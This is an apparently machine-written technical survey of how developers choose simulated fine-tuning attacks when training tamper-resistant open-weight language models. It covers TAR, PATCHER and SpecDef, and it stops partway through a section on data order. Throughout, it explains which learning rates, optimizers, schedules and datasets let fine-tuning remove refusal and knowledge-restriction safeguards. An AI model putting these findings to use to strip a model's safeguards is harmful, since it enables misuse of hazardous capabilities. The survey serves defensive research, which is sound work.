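# Choosing which fine-tuning attacks to simulate when training tamper-resistant language models

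## How simulated fine-tuning attacks enter a model's training

Anyone can download, run and change the weights (trained parameters) of an open-weight language model. Developers usually train safeguards into such a model before releasing it, such as refusing dangerous requests. Tamper-resistant training methods aim to make those safeguards survive when someone later retrains the model to remove them. In some of these methods, the developer simulates attacks during training. The developer attacks the model as an adversary might, measures how much of the safeguard remains, and adjusts the weights so that the next attack of that kind does less damage. Developers cannot simulate every attack, so the result depends on which ones they choose.

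### Why a safeguard on open weights comes off

A company that serves a closed model over the internet can screen requests and answers, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. It loses both options when it releases the weights, because users can easily disable any filter that came with them and nobody can recall existing copies, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They give the example of OpenAI, which rolled back an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic, but had no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

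The remaining safeguards are inside the weights, and fine-tuning can undo them. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. At each step, an optimizer computes how the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the chosen text) changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Developers routinely use this procedure to adapt a model to a new task, and an adversary can run it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Ten such pairs can be enough to undo the safeguards, according to earlier work cited in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists testing against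 deliberate retraining among its priorities.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026), a benchmark for tampering attacks and defenses, sorts defenses by whether they act before a model's release, during someone's later fine-tuning, or after that fine-tuning. Only the first kind suits open-weight models, because the other two require control over the fine-tuning, which the developer gives up by releasing the weights.

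### What the defender wants

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version of the problem and a method for it, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), that later papers still use as a baseline. The paper appeared in August 2024 and then at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

In the threat model, the defender first releases a model with a safeguard in place. The attacker then has unrestricted access to the weights but a limited compute budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. The budget is far below what pre-training requires, since an attacker with enough compute for pre-training could train a model without safeguards instead. The threat model excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a safeguard without changing the weights.

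Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so a defender can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult.

The defender also has to keep the model useful. Tamirisa and colleagues note that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* combines the two aims by seeking the weights with the lowest attack success rate after the attack, among those that keep usefulness above a fixed threshold. In this formulation, the defender doesn't know the attack data, so the attacks simulated in training are guesses.

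Two kinds of safeguard recur in this research, and the measures for them differ enough that their numbers do not compare directly.

Restricting hazardous knowledge aims to produce a model that cannot supply certain expert knowledge, whoever asks. Tamirisa and colleagues measure this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to the hazardous knowledge, as a proxy for it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a defender wants accuracy near 25% both before and after an attack. Tamirisa and colleagues measure usefulness by accuracy on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test over 57 subjects, excluding the subjects close to the restricted one.

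A refusal safeguard leaves the model's knowledge in place and aims to make the model decline to use it for harm. It is measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. A lower ASR is safer, and there is no chance level to compare it with. The TAR paper measures ASR on jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a collection of tests for harmful behaviour, and usefulness on MT-Bench, where a language model grades multi-turn conversations.

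### One round of TAR

TAR nests one training loop inside another. The inner loop simulates an attack, starting from the current defended weights and running for a number of optimization steps. The outer loop trains the defense, and each of its updates uses the weights that the attack produced. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, as follows.

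1. The defender installs an ordinary safeguard, once, before any adversary appears. In these experiments it trains the model so that hazardous text produces internal activations resembling fixed random vectors. This safeguard does not need to resist tampering.
2. The defender samples an attack and runs it on the current weights. In TAR's training these attacks last 64 steps.
3. At the attacked weights, the defender computes a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that it has kept out of the attacker's data. For hazardous knowledge this loss rewards high entropy, meaning predictions spread evenly over all possible next words, because simply maximizing the attacker's own loss spoiled only the first few attack steps.
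4. The defender computes the gradient of that loss, the direction in which the weights should move. It uses a first-order shortcut: it treats the displacement caused by the attack as a constant and applies the gradient found at the attacked weights directly to the weights from before the attack.
5. On ordinary text, and at the weights from before the attack, the defender computes a second gradient that preserves general ability.
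6. It adds the two gradients in fixed proportions, updates the pre-attack weights, and starts again from step 2.

The defender makes 750 such updates for hazardous knowledge and 100 for refusal. The attacked weights never become part of the released model. The defender uses them only to determine which way to move the defended weights.

In symbols, the defender solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

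where

- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after an attack that started from $\theta$;
- $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of attacks available in training, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over attacks drawn from it;
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, low when the safeguard has survived, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$ is the text on which the defender computes it;
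- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the retain loss, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary text that goes with it;
- $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ are fixed numbers that weigh the two losses against each other, 4.0 and 1.0 for biosecurity.

The retain loss combines the usual next-word prediction loss with the squared distance between the model's internal activations and those of the model as it was after step 1. This second term penalizes any change in how the model processes harmless text.

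The retain loss is computed on $\theta$, the model that an ordinary user downloads, while the tamper-resistance loss is computed only on $\text{attack}(\theta)$, the model after a simulated attack. Neither term directly rewards safety before an attack, which helps explain why the model is given an initial safeguard.

### What there is to choose

Many settings define each attack in the formula, and together they make up its attack configuration. Two attacks on the same model are different if any setting differs. The biosecurity configurations used in TAR's training show how many of these settings a defender may hold fixed.

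| Entry in the configuration | TAR's biosecurity adversaries |
| --- | --- |
| Data and their order | Either of two biology collections, or harmless text followed by biology text |
| Loss | Next-word prediction on those data |
| Optimizer | AdamW, a standard choice |
| Learning rate (size of each step) | Two values, one double the other |
| Schedule (how the learning rate changes) | No warm-up period |
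| Batch size (examples per step) | 64 |
| Number of steps | 64 |
| Form of weight update | Full-parameter: every weight may change |

Combining three data set-ups with two learning rates gives six configurations, with everything else held constant. A defender who wants a broader set has three separate decisions to make, though the single symbol $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ tends to obscure the distinctions between them.

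Training simulates only the attack configurations in a chosen set. TAR's six configurations do not include low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small matrix to add to each chosen weight matrix. LoRA attacks therefore contribute nothing to the average over simulated attacks, and any resistance to them has to carry over from training against full-parameter attacks. Some resistance does carry over, but Tamirisa and colleagues found uneven robustness to parameter-efficient attacks and to some learning rates not used in training. They attribute this to the method's sensitivity to the adversaries sampled in training.

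The weight of each configuration in the average depends on how often it is drawn. With a finite set, the average is $\sum_i p_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}_i(\theta))$, where $p_i$ is the probability of drawing configuration $i$. If a defender draws one attack nine times out of ten and another one time out of ten, lowering the loss under the common attack by 0.1 improves the objective as much as lowering it under the rare attack by 0.9. A configuration can therefore be in the training set and still have little influence on the finished model. Changing $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ does not help, because it multiplies the loss under every attack by the same factor relative to the retain loss.

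The last decision is whether the attacks are sampled independently. At each update, the defender estimates the average gradient from a small number of attacks, $K$ in TAR's algorithm. If the attacks are independent and the gradient from a single one has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $K$ has variance $\sigma^2/K$. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance is $\sigma^2\,(1+(K-1)\rho)/K$. For 16 attacks with a correlation of 0.5, the variance is about $0.53\,\sigma^2$, slightly worse than the $0.5\,\sigma^2$ from two independent attacks. This matters in practice because TAR treats several points along one 64-step run as separate attacks, and those points share their data, optimizer and learning rate. For the same reason, the paper uses $K$ for both the number of attacks and the length of a run. Reusing a run also adds shorter attacks to the distribution, since a point partway through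 it is where a shorter attack would have stopped.

### Whether the adversaries matter

The choice of simulated attacks would matter little if most of the tamper resistance came from the initial safeguard. To check this, Tamirisa and colleagues left out one part of the method at a time, ran their suite of 26 fine-tuning attacks on each biosecurity model, and averaged the results. The attacks last 500 steps by default.

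| Biosecurity model | General accuracy before attack (%) | WMDP accuracy before attack (%) | WMDP accuracy after attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Adversarial phase only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Full TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Before any attack, the initial safeguard alone appears to work very well, with accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. After the attacks, average accuracy is 61.6%, so the attackers have recovered about 80% of the undefended model's advantage over guessing. Adding the adversarial phase lowers average accuracy after the attacks to 35.2% and the recovered share to about 22%.

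TAR without the initial safeguard scores 35.5% after attack, almost the same as full TAR, so practically all the measured resistance comes from training against simulated adversaries. The initial safeguard instead lowers accuracy before attack, from 47.3% to 28.1%. Four other knowledge-restriction methods that Tamirisa and colleagues tested without an adversarial phase scored between 61.3% and 66.0% after attack, much like the initial safeguard alone.

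The 35.2% figure calls for some caution. It is an average, so it can hide a few attacks that succeed completely. The method's developers also built the test suite, and they added some attacks when those attacks broke intermediate versions. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that where TAR keeps hazardous accuracy low after an attack, general accuracy is low too. Part of the resistance may therefore come from the model breaking down under attack rather than from a selective loss of hazardous knowledge. They find this acceptable because, they argue, keeping the attacked model useful is the attacker's problem. But a broken model and one that lacks only the hazardous knowledge would get the same WMDP score.

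The gain from simulated adversaries is much smaller for refusal. TAR started from the refusal training that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had, so the original model is a rough baseline for training without simulated adversaries. Across five attacks, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 72.5% for the original and 63.9% for the TAR model. Before any attack, the TAR model was less safe, with an ASR of 31.4% compared with 14.7% for the original. It also scored lower on MT-Bench, at 6.3 compared with 8.1. The strong evidence that simulated adversaries help comes from hazardous knowledge, and it doesn't justify assuming an equally large effect for refusal.

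### TAR as a starting point

TAR is a convenient reference because its objective contains the adversary distribution as an explicit term, so many later proposals can be described by what they change in that objective. It is not the best defense available in 2026. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses, and searched over attack settings for each pair of model and attack. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that left the model with at least nine-tenths of its general accuracy. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The TAR model released by its developers had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted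 for 8 percentage points of that gap, so not all of it reflects lost knowledge.

Other groups have reported worse results for TAR. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, and reports an attack success rate of 91.2% after one harmful fine-tuning attack. The rate was 56.0% for a baseline of plain supervised fine-tuning and 18.2% for PATCHER, the paper's own method, which also trains against simulated attacks but makes them longer. This is weak evidence against TAR because a competing group reran a delicate method on a new model, but a score worse than the baseline's is hard to explain by bad luck alone.

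For hazardous knowledge, filtering the pre-training data has protected models better than simulating attacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the pre-training data so that the model never learned it, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. They left TAR out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and in earlier tests had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency. Filtering requires training a model from scratch, so a developer cannot use it to protect a finished model.

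## Learning rates, optimizers and schedules

A fine-tuning attack starts from the defended weights and changes them step by step. The data and the loss influence the direction of each change, while the optimizer, the learning rate and its schedule determine the size. Two attacks that train on the same harmful text for the same number of steps can therefore end with weights that are far apart.

### How far an attack can move each weight

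Adam, and the variant AdamW that TAR simulates, keep two running averages for every weight: $m$, the average of recent gradients, and $v$, the average of their squares. Each step changes the weight by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (AdamW also shrinks each weight very slightly at every step.) If the gradient is $g$ at every step, then $m=g$ and $\sqrt{v}=|g|$, so the weight moves by about $\eta$ however large or small $g$ is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m$ stays near zero while $\sqrt{v}$ does not, and the weight moves less. A weight can move further than $\eta$ when a large gradient follows a long run of tiny ones, but with the usual settings only by a factor of about three.

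The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps gives a rough upper limit on how far an attack moves each weight. One of TAR's simulated attacks runs for 64 steps at a rate of $4\times10^{-5}$, so it can move each weight by up to about 0.0026. A test attack of 500 steps at the same rate can move each weight by up to 0.02, almost eight times as far. Real attacks stay below these limits because their steps partly cancel. If the steps had random signs, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps. The two attacks would then move each weight by about 0.0003 and 0.0009, so the longer one would go less than three times as far.

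Unlike Adam, plain gradient descent moves each weight by $\eta g$, the learning rate times the gradient, so smaller gradients produce smaller steps. With a steady gradient of 0.001 and a learning rate of $4\times10^{-5}$, Adam moves a weight by 0.02 over 500 steps, while plain gradient descent moves it by 0.00002. Momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one, reduces this gap by a factor of about ten at a common setting. Even with momentum, an attack that uses gradient descent can be far weaker than one that uses Adam at the same learning rate.

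The choice of optimizer in simulated attacks also affects what kind of resistance the model learns. Suppose training changes the weights so that harmful text produces very small gradients. Plain gradient descent would make slow progress, but Adam would move almost as fast as before because it divides out the size of the gradient. A defender who simulated only plain gradient descent could end up with this kind of resistance without noticing.

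Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole weight matrices. For a square matrix, it turns the averaged gradient into a matrix whose rows are approximately perpendicular and of length one. Many matrices in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model are 4,096 by 4,096, so the entries in each of these rows have a typical size of 1/64. A Muon step therefore moves a typical weight by only 1/64 of the learning rate, unless the software rescales the result, as some versions do.

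A linear warm-up over 30 steps lowers the ceiling on how far the weights can move by about 15 full-size steps, which is 3% of a 500-step attack but would be almost a quarter of a 64-step one. Cosine decay, which gradually lowers the learning rate to zero, roughly halves the ceiling. Warm-up also makes an attack's first steps smaller. Without it, practically every weight takes a full-size step at once, because the ratio in the formula is plus or minus one on Adam's first step. A defense that works by disrupting those full-size first steps might not work against an attack that starts with smaller ones.

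Doubling the batch size lowers the standard deviation of the gradient noise by about 30%, so successive steps cancel each other less.

### The settings that TAR covers

Tamirisa and colleagues kept nearly all of these settings the same in TAR's training and varied them in the tests. The settings for hazardous knowledge were as follows.

| Setting | Simulated in training | Added in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
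| Optimizer | AdamW | Adadelta, gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, schedule-free AdamW |
| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Schedule | No warm-up | 30 steps of warm-up, or repeated decay and restart |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 and 128 |

Of the 26 biosecurity attacks, 16 change at least one of these settings. Fifteen of those change exactly one, and the other combines the low learning rate with warm-up. All 16 use a collection of biology text that also appears in TAR's training. The tests therefore show how well TAR resists one unfamiliar setting at a time, but not, for example, how well it resists a new optimizer combined with new data.

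The range of learning rates is narrow, and no test uses a rate above the highest one in training. In the knowledge tests, the only rate not used in training is a tenth of the lower training rate. For refusal, Tamirisa and colleagues trained with $2\times10^{-6}$ as well as the two rates used in knowledge training, and tested at $1\times10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$.

In the knowledge tests, the uneven robustness to unseen learning rates that Tamirisa and colleagues reported can only refer to $2\times10^{-6}$, which is lower than any rate used in training. Over 500 steps, an attack at this rate can move each weight by at most about 0.001, whereas a simulated attack at the higher rate can move it by up to 0.0026. If the slower attack did better than the simulated ones, distance can't explain why. It may have found a route that they missed, because many small steps follow the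 slope of the loss more closely than a few large ones.

The optimizer tests are harder to interpret. In four of their 26 attacks, Tamirisa and colleagues used Adadelta or Nesterov gradient descent at the same nominal learning rates as AdamW. Adadelta, as first proposed, sets its own step size and has no learning rate. Software versions multiply that step by a learning rate, so a rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ makes each step 50,000 times smaller. Surviving one of these attacks is evidence of tamper resistance only if the same attack succeeds on a model without tamper-resistance training, and Tamirisa and colleagues report that even ordinary safeguards withstood a small number of their attacks.

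They suggest that future work could easily fix the remaining weaknesses by adding the missing attacks to training. But their evidence comes from an attack with a different data order, and they did not test the fix for learning rates or optimizers.

### Sweeping the learning rate

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran AdamW attacks at five learning rates on models with various defenses. They counted the steps until accuracy on the biosecurity part of WMDP passed 60%, and stopped after about 510 steps. The table compares TAR with ELM, which removes knowledge without simulating attacks. The last column is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps TAR lasted.

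| Learning rate | Steps to break ELM | Steps to break TAR | Ceiling on movement per weight for TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1\times10^{-6}$ | 120 | Not broken after 510 | 0.0005 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 33 | 126 | 0.0006 |
| $8\times10^{-6}$ | 30 | 76 | 0.0006 |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 23 | 66 | 0.0007 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 20 | 66 | 0.0020 |

TAR slowed the attacker down, lasting longer than ELM at every learning rate. At the lowest rate, accuracy rose only from 29.0% before the attack to 30.7% when it stopped, the lowest final accuracy among the nine earlier defenses tested at that rate. At the other four rates, TAR failed within about 130 steps.

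Some of the difference may be due to attack length. At the three middle rates, TAR breaks at nearly the same product of learning rate and steps (last column), about 0.0006 to 0.0007. The attack at $1\times10^{-6}$ stopped at 0.0005, so it may have been too short. Length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy had hardly begun to rise in that attack, and at $3\times10^{-5}$ the product is three times larger. Still, surviving an attack at a low learning rate is weak evidence of tamper resistance unless the attack had enough steps to compensate.

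TAR also failed at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, which lies between the two rates that Tamirisa and colleagues simulated. The attack took 66 steps, about as long as their simulated attacks. In their own tests, TAR kept average accuracy low over attacks of 500 steps, many of them at similar rates. The two evaluations use different versions of Llama, and other settings may also differ. Still, training against nearby learning rates was not enough here, so the limited range of rates in TAR's training cannot explain all its failures.

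The attacker's learning rate also affects how well defenses built without simulated attacks hold up. When Rosati and colleagues attacked one of the filtered-data models from *Deep Ignorance* at a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$, accuracy was still 47.6% after 510 steps. At $3\times10^{-5}$, accuracy passed 60% after about 126 steps.

Their comparison of optimizers shows that holding the nominal learning rate fixed can be misleading. On a model with ELM and no other defense, AdamW at $1\times10^{-5}$ passed 60% in about 26 steps. Muon at the same rate had reached only 29% after 765 steps, but at $5\times10^{-5}$ it passed 60% in about 316. If each Muon step moves a typical weight by 1/64 of the rate, those 316 steps could move it by about 0.00025. AdamW needed a movement of between 0.00012 and 0.001, depending on its rate. On this rough estimate, Muon at $1\times10^{-5}$ failed because it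 hardly moved the weights. Rosati and colleagues report that Muon and other optimizers that account for the curvature of the loss undid earlier defenses very easily.

Curvature also limits how far an attacker can raise the learning rate. On a bowl-shaped loss $\tfrac{1}{2}Lw^2$ with curvature $L$, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta L$ at each step. It converges if $\eta$ is below $2/L$ and diverges above that. Rosati and colleagues note that many language models fail to learn with rates below about $10^{-6}$. An attacker has to work between these limits, so a defender would want to simulate attacks across the same range.

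Rosati and colleagues instead try to eliminate the range of learning rates at which an attack works, without simulating any attack. Their method, SpecDef, greatly increases the curvature while leaving the model's outputs nearly unchanged. With SpecDef's stronger settings, training with AdamW made the model break down at all five learning rates, usually within 10 to 20 steps. But they prove that an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by enlarging the model, using resources that grow linearly with its size. They recommend SpecDef against accidental misuse and unskilled attackers, and do not claim that it stops a determined attacker.

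### A defense trained with one optimizer and one rate

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* gives the most direct evidence on which attacks a defense can miss when it is trained against a narrow range of settings. Its method, PATCHER, adds the weight change from a simulated attack to the model and trains the model to stay safe with that change in place. Every simulated attack uses AdamW with a learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 4. The standard test attack uses the same settings for 2,000 steps, and further tests change one setting at a time.

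The table compares the average ASR of PATCHER and the baseline, plain fine-tuning on safe answers, over three sets of harmful requests. The model is Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Change to the test attack | Baseline ASR (%) | PATCHER ASR (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| Learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$ | 57.3 | 44.7 |
| Learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | 79.9 | 64.4 |
| Learning rate $1\times10^{-4}$ | 70.2 | 59.1 |
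| RMSProp | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Muon | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Cosine decay | 39.8 | 28.0 |
| Warm-up, then constant rate | 38.9 | 23.9 |
| Batch size 8 | 37.4 | 31.3 |
| Batch size 16 | 31.9 | 19.7 |

Comparison with the baseline helps distinguish attacks that are stronger in general from attacks that get around PATCHER in particular. Doubling the learning rate raises the baseline's ASR by 6 percentage points and PATCHER's by 24. Switching to RMSProp raises them by 5 and 24 points. Neither change makes the attack much more effective against an ordinary model, but each removes most of PATCHER's advantage. We would expect this pattern if the defense had partly specialized in AdamW at $1\times10^{-5}$.

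The RMSProp result is surprising because RMSProp is similar to Adam. Both divide the gradient by its recent size, though RMSProp usually has no momentum. It may matter that common software does not correct RMSProp's running average for starting at zero, as it does Adam's. The average is therefore too small at first, and the first step can be about ten times the nominal rate. PATCHER's simulated attacks never start with steps that large. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation.

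The low ASR under Muon is weak evidence of PATCHER's robustness, since the baseline's ASR under Muon is also only 7.1%. Rosati and colleagues' results suggest that the learning rate was too low for Muon.

The attack success rates for both PATCHER and the baseline peak at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and fall at $1\times10^{-4}$. The higher rate may damage the model so much that it no longer writes coherent answers, and the judge counts a response as a success only if it completely fulfils the request. If a sweep measures only safety, a model that the attack has broken can therefore look like one that resisted it.

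The opposite mistake is to choose attack settings purely for the highest harmfulness score. When Hossain and colleagues did this, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with harmful requests but may not be able to give much useful help. Both mistakes are reasons to measure usefulness as well as safety after an attack.

Changing the schedule or batch size has smaller effects, with no clear pattern. Cosine decay lowers the baseline's ASR, as expected from an attack that moves the weights less, but raises PATCHER's by 7 points. A batch size of 8 raises PATCHER's ASR by about 10 points, while a batch size of 16 leaves it unchanged. The standard results average five runs, but the results for the changed settings have no measure of spread, so differences of a few points may be noise.

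The learning rate also matters for LoRA attacks. With rank-32 matrices, raising the rate from $1\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ increases PATCHER's ASR from 0.7% to 61.0%, and the baseline's from 1.3% to 67.5%. Testing only at the lower rate would make nearly any defense look good, because even the baseline's ASR is just 1.3% there.

PATCHER's theoretical analysis doesn't cover these mismatches, because it assumes plain gradient descent and the same learning rate in the simulated and real attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* acknowledges that some learning rates and optimizers remain a threat and proposes simulating a wider variety of both, but doesn't test this.

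The version of TAR in the paper's comparison was trained on three learning rates, from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-5}$, and still had an ASR between 80% and 90% at all the higher rates tested. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on more rates, because TAR and PATCHER also differ in their losses and in the length of their simulated attacks. Isolating that effect would require training the same defense twice with the same total compute, once on a narrow range of rates and once on a wide one.

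### Choosing settings when the attacker can search

An attacker can try many settings after the model's release and keep whichever works best. Hossain and colleagues imitate this with 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. Developers have to repeat the search for each defended model, because the settings that work best against an ordinary model may not expose a defense's weakness. In the PATCHER tests, RMSProp barely changed the baseline's ASR, so a search on the baseline alone would have given little reason to select it.

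They also used a search to help build defenses. First they looked for the strongest settings of a LoRA attack, deliberately weakened by limiting it to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, on an undefended model. Then they tuned each defense's settings against that attack, and finally searched for new attack settings against the tuned defenses. Under the weakened attack, the harmfulness score of Booster, a defense that simulates a single harmful step, fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, every version of the two defenses they tuned scored at least 0.82, so tuning against one attack helped against similar attacks but not against a much stronger one.

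A defender could also draw the learning rate from a continuous range instead of a short list. The rates in the evaluations above run from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, a factor of 100, while those in TAR's knowledge training span a factor of two. If the defender samples uniformly from the wider range, about 91% of draws fall above $10^{-5}$, so training includes few attacks with low learning rates. Sampling the logarithm of the rate uniformly puts half the draws below $10^{-5}$.

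Attacks with low learning rates also need more steps to move the weights the same distance. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 64 steps can move a weight by at most 0.000064, so a simulated attack of that length would probably leave the safeguard intact and teach the model very little. TAR's loss for hazardous knowledge rewards spread-out predictions after the attack, but an attack at the highest learning rates can produce these by wrecking the model, without any help from the defense. A defender can screen for both problems by running each candidate attack on a model with an ordinary safeguard and keeping those that remove the safeguard but leave the model useful.

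## The data, their order and the attacker's loss

An attack's data and loss mainly affect the direction in which the weights move. This matters because a short move in one direction may remove a safeguard that would remain after a longer move in another.

Let $S$ be a safety loss that is low while the safeguard works. Let $g_S$ be its gradient, and let $g_A$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss on the attacker's data. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$, which changes the safety loss by about

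$$\Delta S\approx-\eta\,g_S\cdot g_A=-\eta\,\|g_S\|\,\|g_A\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. For gradients of a given size, a step does the most damage when they point in opposite directions, so that $\cos\varphi=-1$. When they are perpendicular, a small step leaves the safety loss almost unchanged.

A long attack vector $\delta$ (the total change in the weights) can do damage even when it is perpendicular to $g_S$, because the loss surface curves. The safety loss $S$ then changes by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $S$. Training against one attack vector can reduce this quantity along that vector and leave it high along others.

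Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, show that unrelated data can undo a safeguard. They removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight chat model, with two standard methods that don't simulate attacks. Then they fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model's accuracy on biosecurity questions recovered as the maths training went on, even though fine-tuning on maths changes the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to fine-tuning on the hazardous text. Accuracy also recovered when they fine-tuned on news articles.

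Their remedy uses a single harmless dataset and no inner loop. They multiply the model's output by a number $w$, compute the derivative of the fine-tuning loss with respect to $w$ at $w=1$, and penalize its square. A derivative of zero means that rescaling the output would not lower the fine-tuning loss, which is an easily computed sign that fine-tuning has little to change. This penalty improved robustness by an average of 23% over one of the standard methods across six fine-tuning tasks. Training with one dataset can therefore give some protection against fine-tuning on others, at least when the later fine-tuning is on harmless tasks such as maths or sentiment analysis.

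Tamirisa and colleagues ran a similar check on TAR. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics text raised its WMDP accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This was a mild test, though, because they used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$.

### The text in TAR's simulated attacks

TAR's biosecurity attackers train on text from two collections. The first comes from the Pile, a large public dataset for pre-training. Tamirisa and colleagues had a language model label each biology-related Pile passage as cell biology or not. The attacker trains on the 7,558 cell-biology passages, and the other 42,426 serve as harmless text. The second collection is Camel AI Biology, a set of biology problems and solutions written by a language model, which Tamirisa and colleagues packed into 54,258 samples of about 188 words each.

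Cell biology stands in here for the knowledge that the defender wants to restrict. A third collection, 598,933 samples of hazardous biology, matches the subject of the WMDP questions much more closely and was reserved for the tests. However, only two of the 26 test attacks use it. Twenty train solely on the cell-biology passages from the Pile, so most of the tests use familiar data and vary the other settings.

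The refusal tests are stricter in this respect. The simulated attacks train the model on harmful replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. All five test attacks instead use Toxic-DPO, a set of 541 chats in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. This difference may help explain why TAR gained so much less on refusal, although the two experiments also differ in their losses, safeguards and numbers of training rounds.

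Within each hazardous collection, the simulated attacker gets 80% of the samples, and the defender computes the tamper-resistance loss on the other 20%. Tamirisa and colleagues base this split on a result in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018), in which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman trained small image classifiers to learn new handwritten characters from a few examples. The relevant experiment used first-order MAML, an earlier method by other researchers, which also has an inner loop and uses only the gradient from the last inner batch for the outer update.

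When they cycled through one set of examples, training worked well with up to four inner steps. At five steps, the last batch began to repeat earlier examples and performance dropped. Changing the size of the outer step did not fix this, but taking the last batch from separate data did. They suggest that after a few steps on an example, its gradient no longer contains much useful information.

The same problem could arise in TAR, because an attacked model has already adapted to the attacker's passages. The loss on those passages would partly measure memorization, whereas the defender wants to know whether related knowledge has returned. Tamirisa and colleagues report no comparison of TAR with and without the split, so the size of its benefit for language models is unknown. The split also gives the attacker and the defender different passages from the same collections, so it does not prepare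 the model for an attacker with a different source.

### Harmless text before hazardous text

Two attackers who train on the same data in different orders can end up with different weights. Early versions of TAR failed against attacks that combined harmless and hazardous text in sequence, so Tamirisa and colleagues added such an attack to the attacks simulated in training. It trains first on harmless text, a mixture of the other biology passages and general chat, and then on the cell-biology passages.

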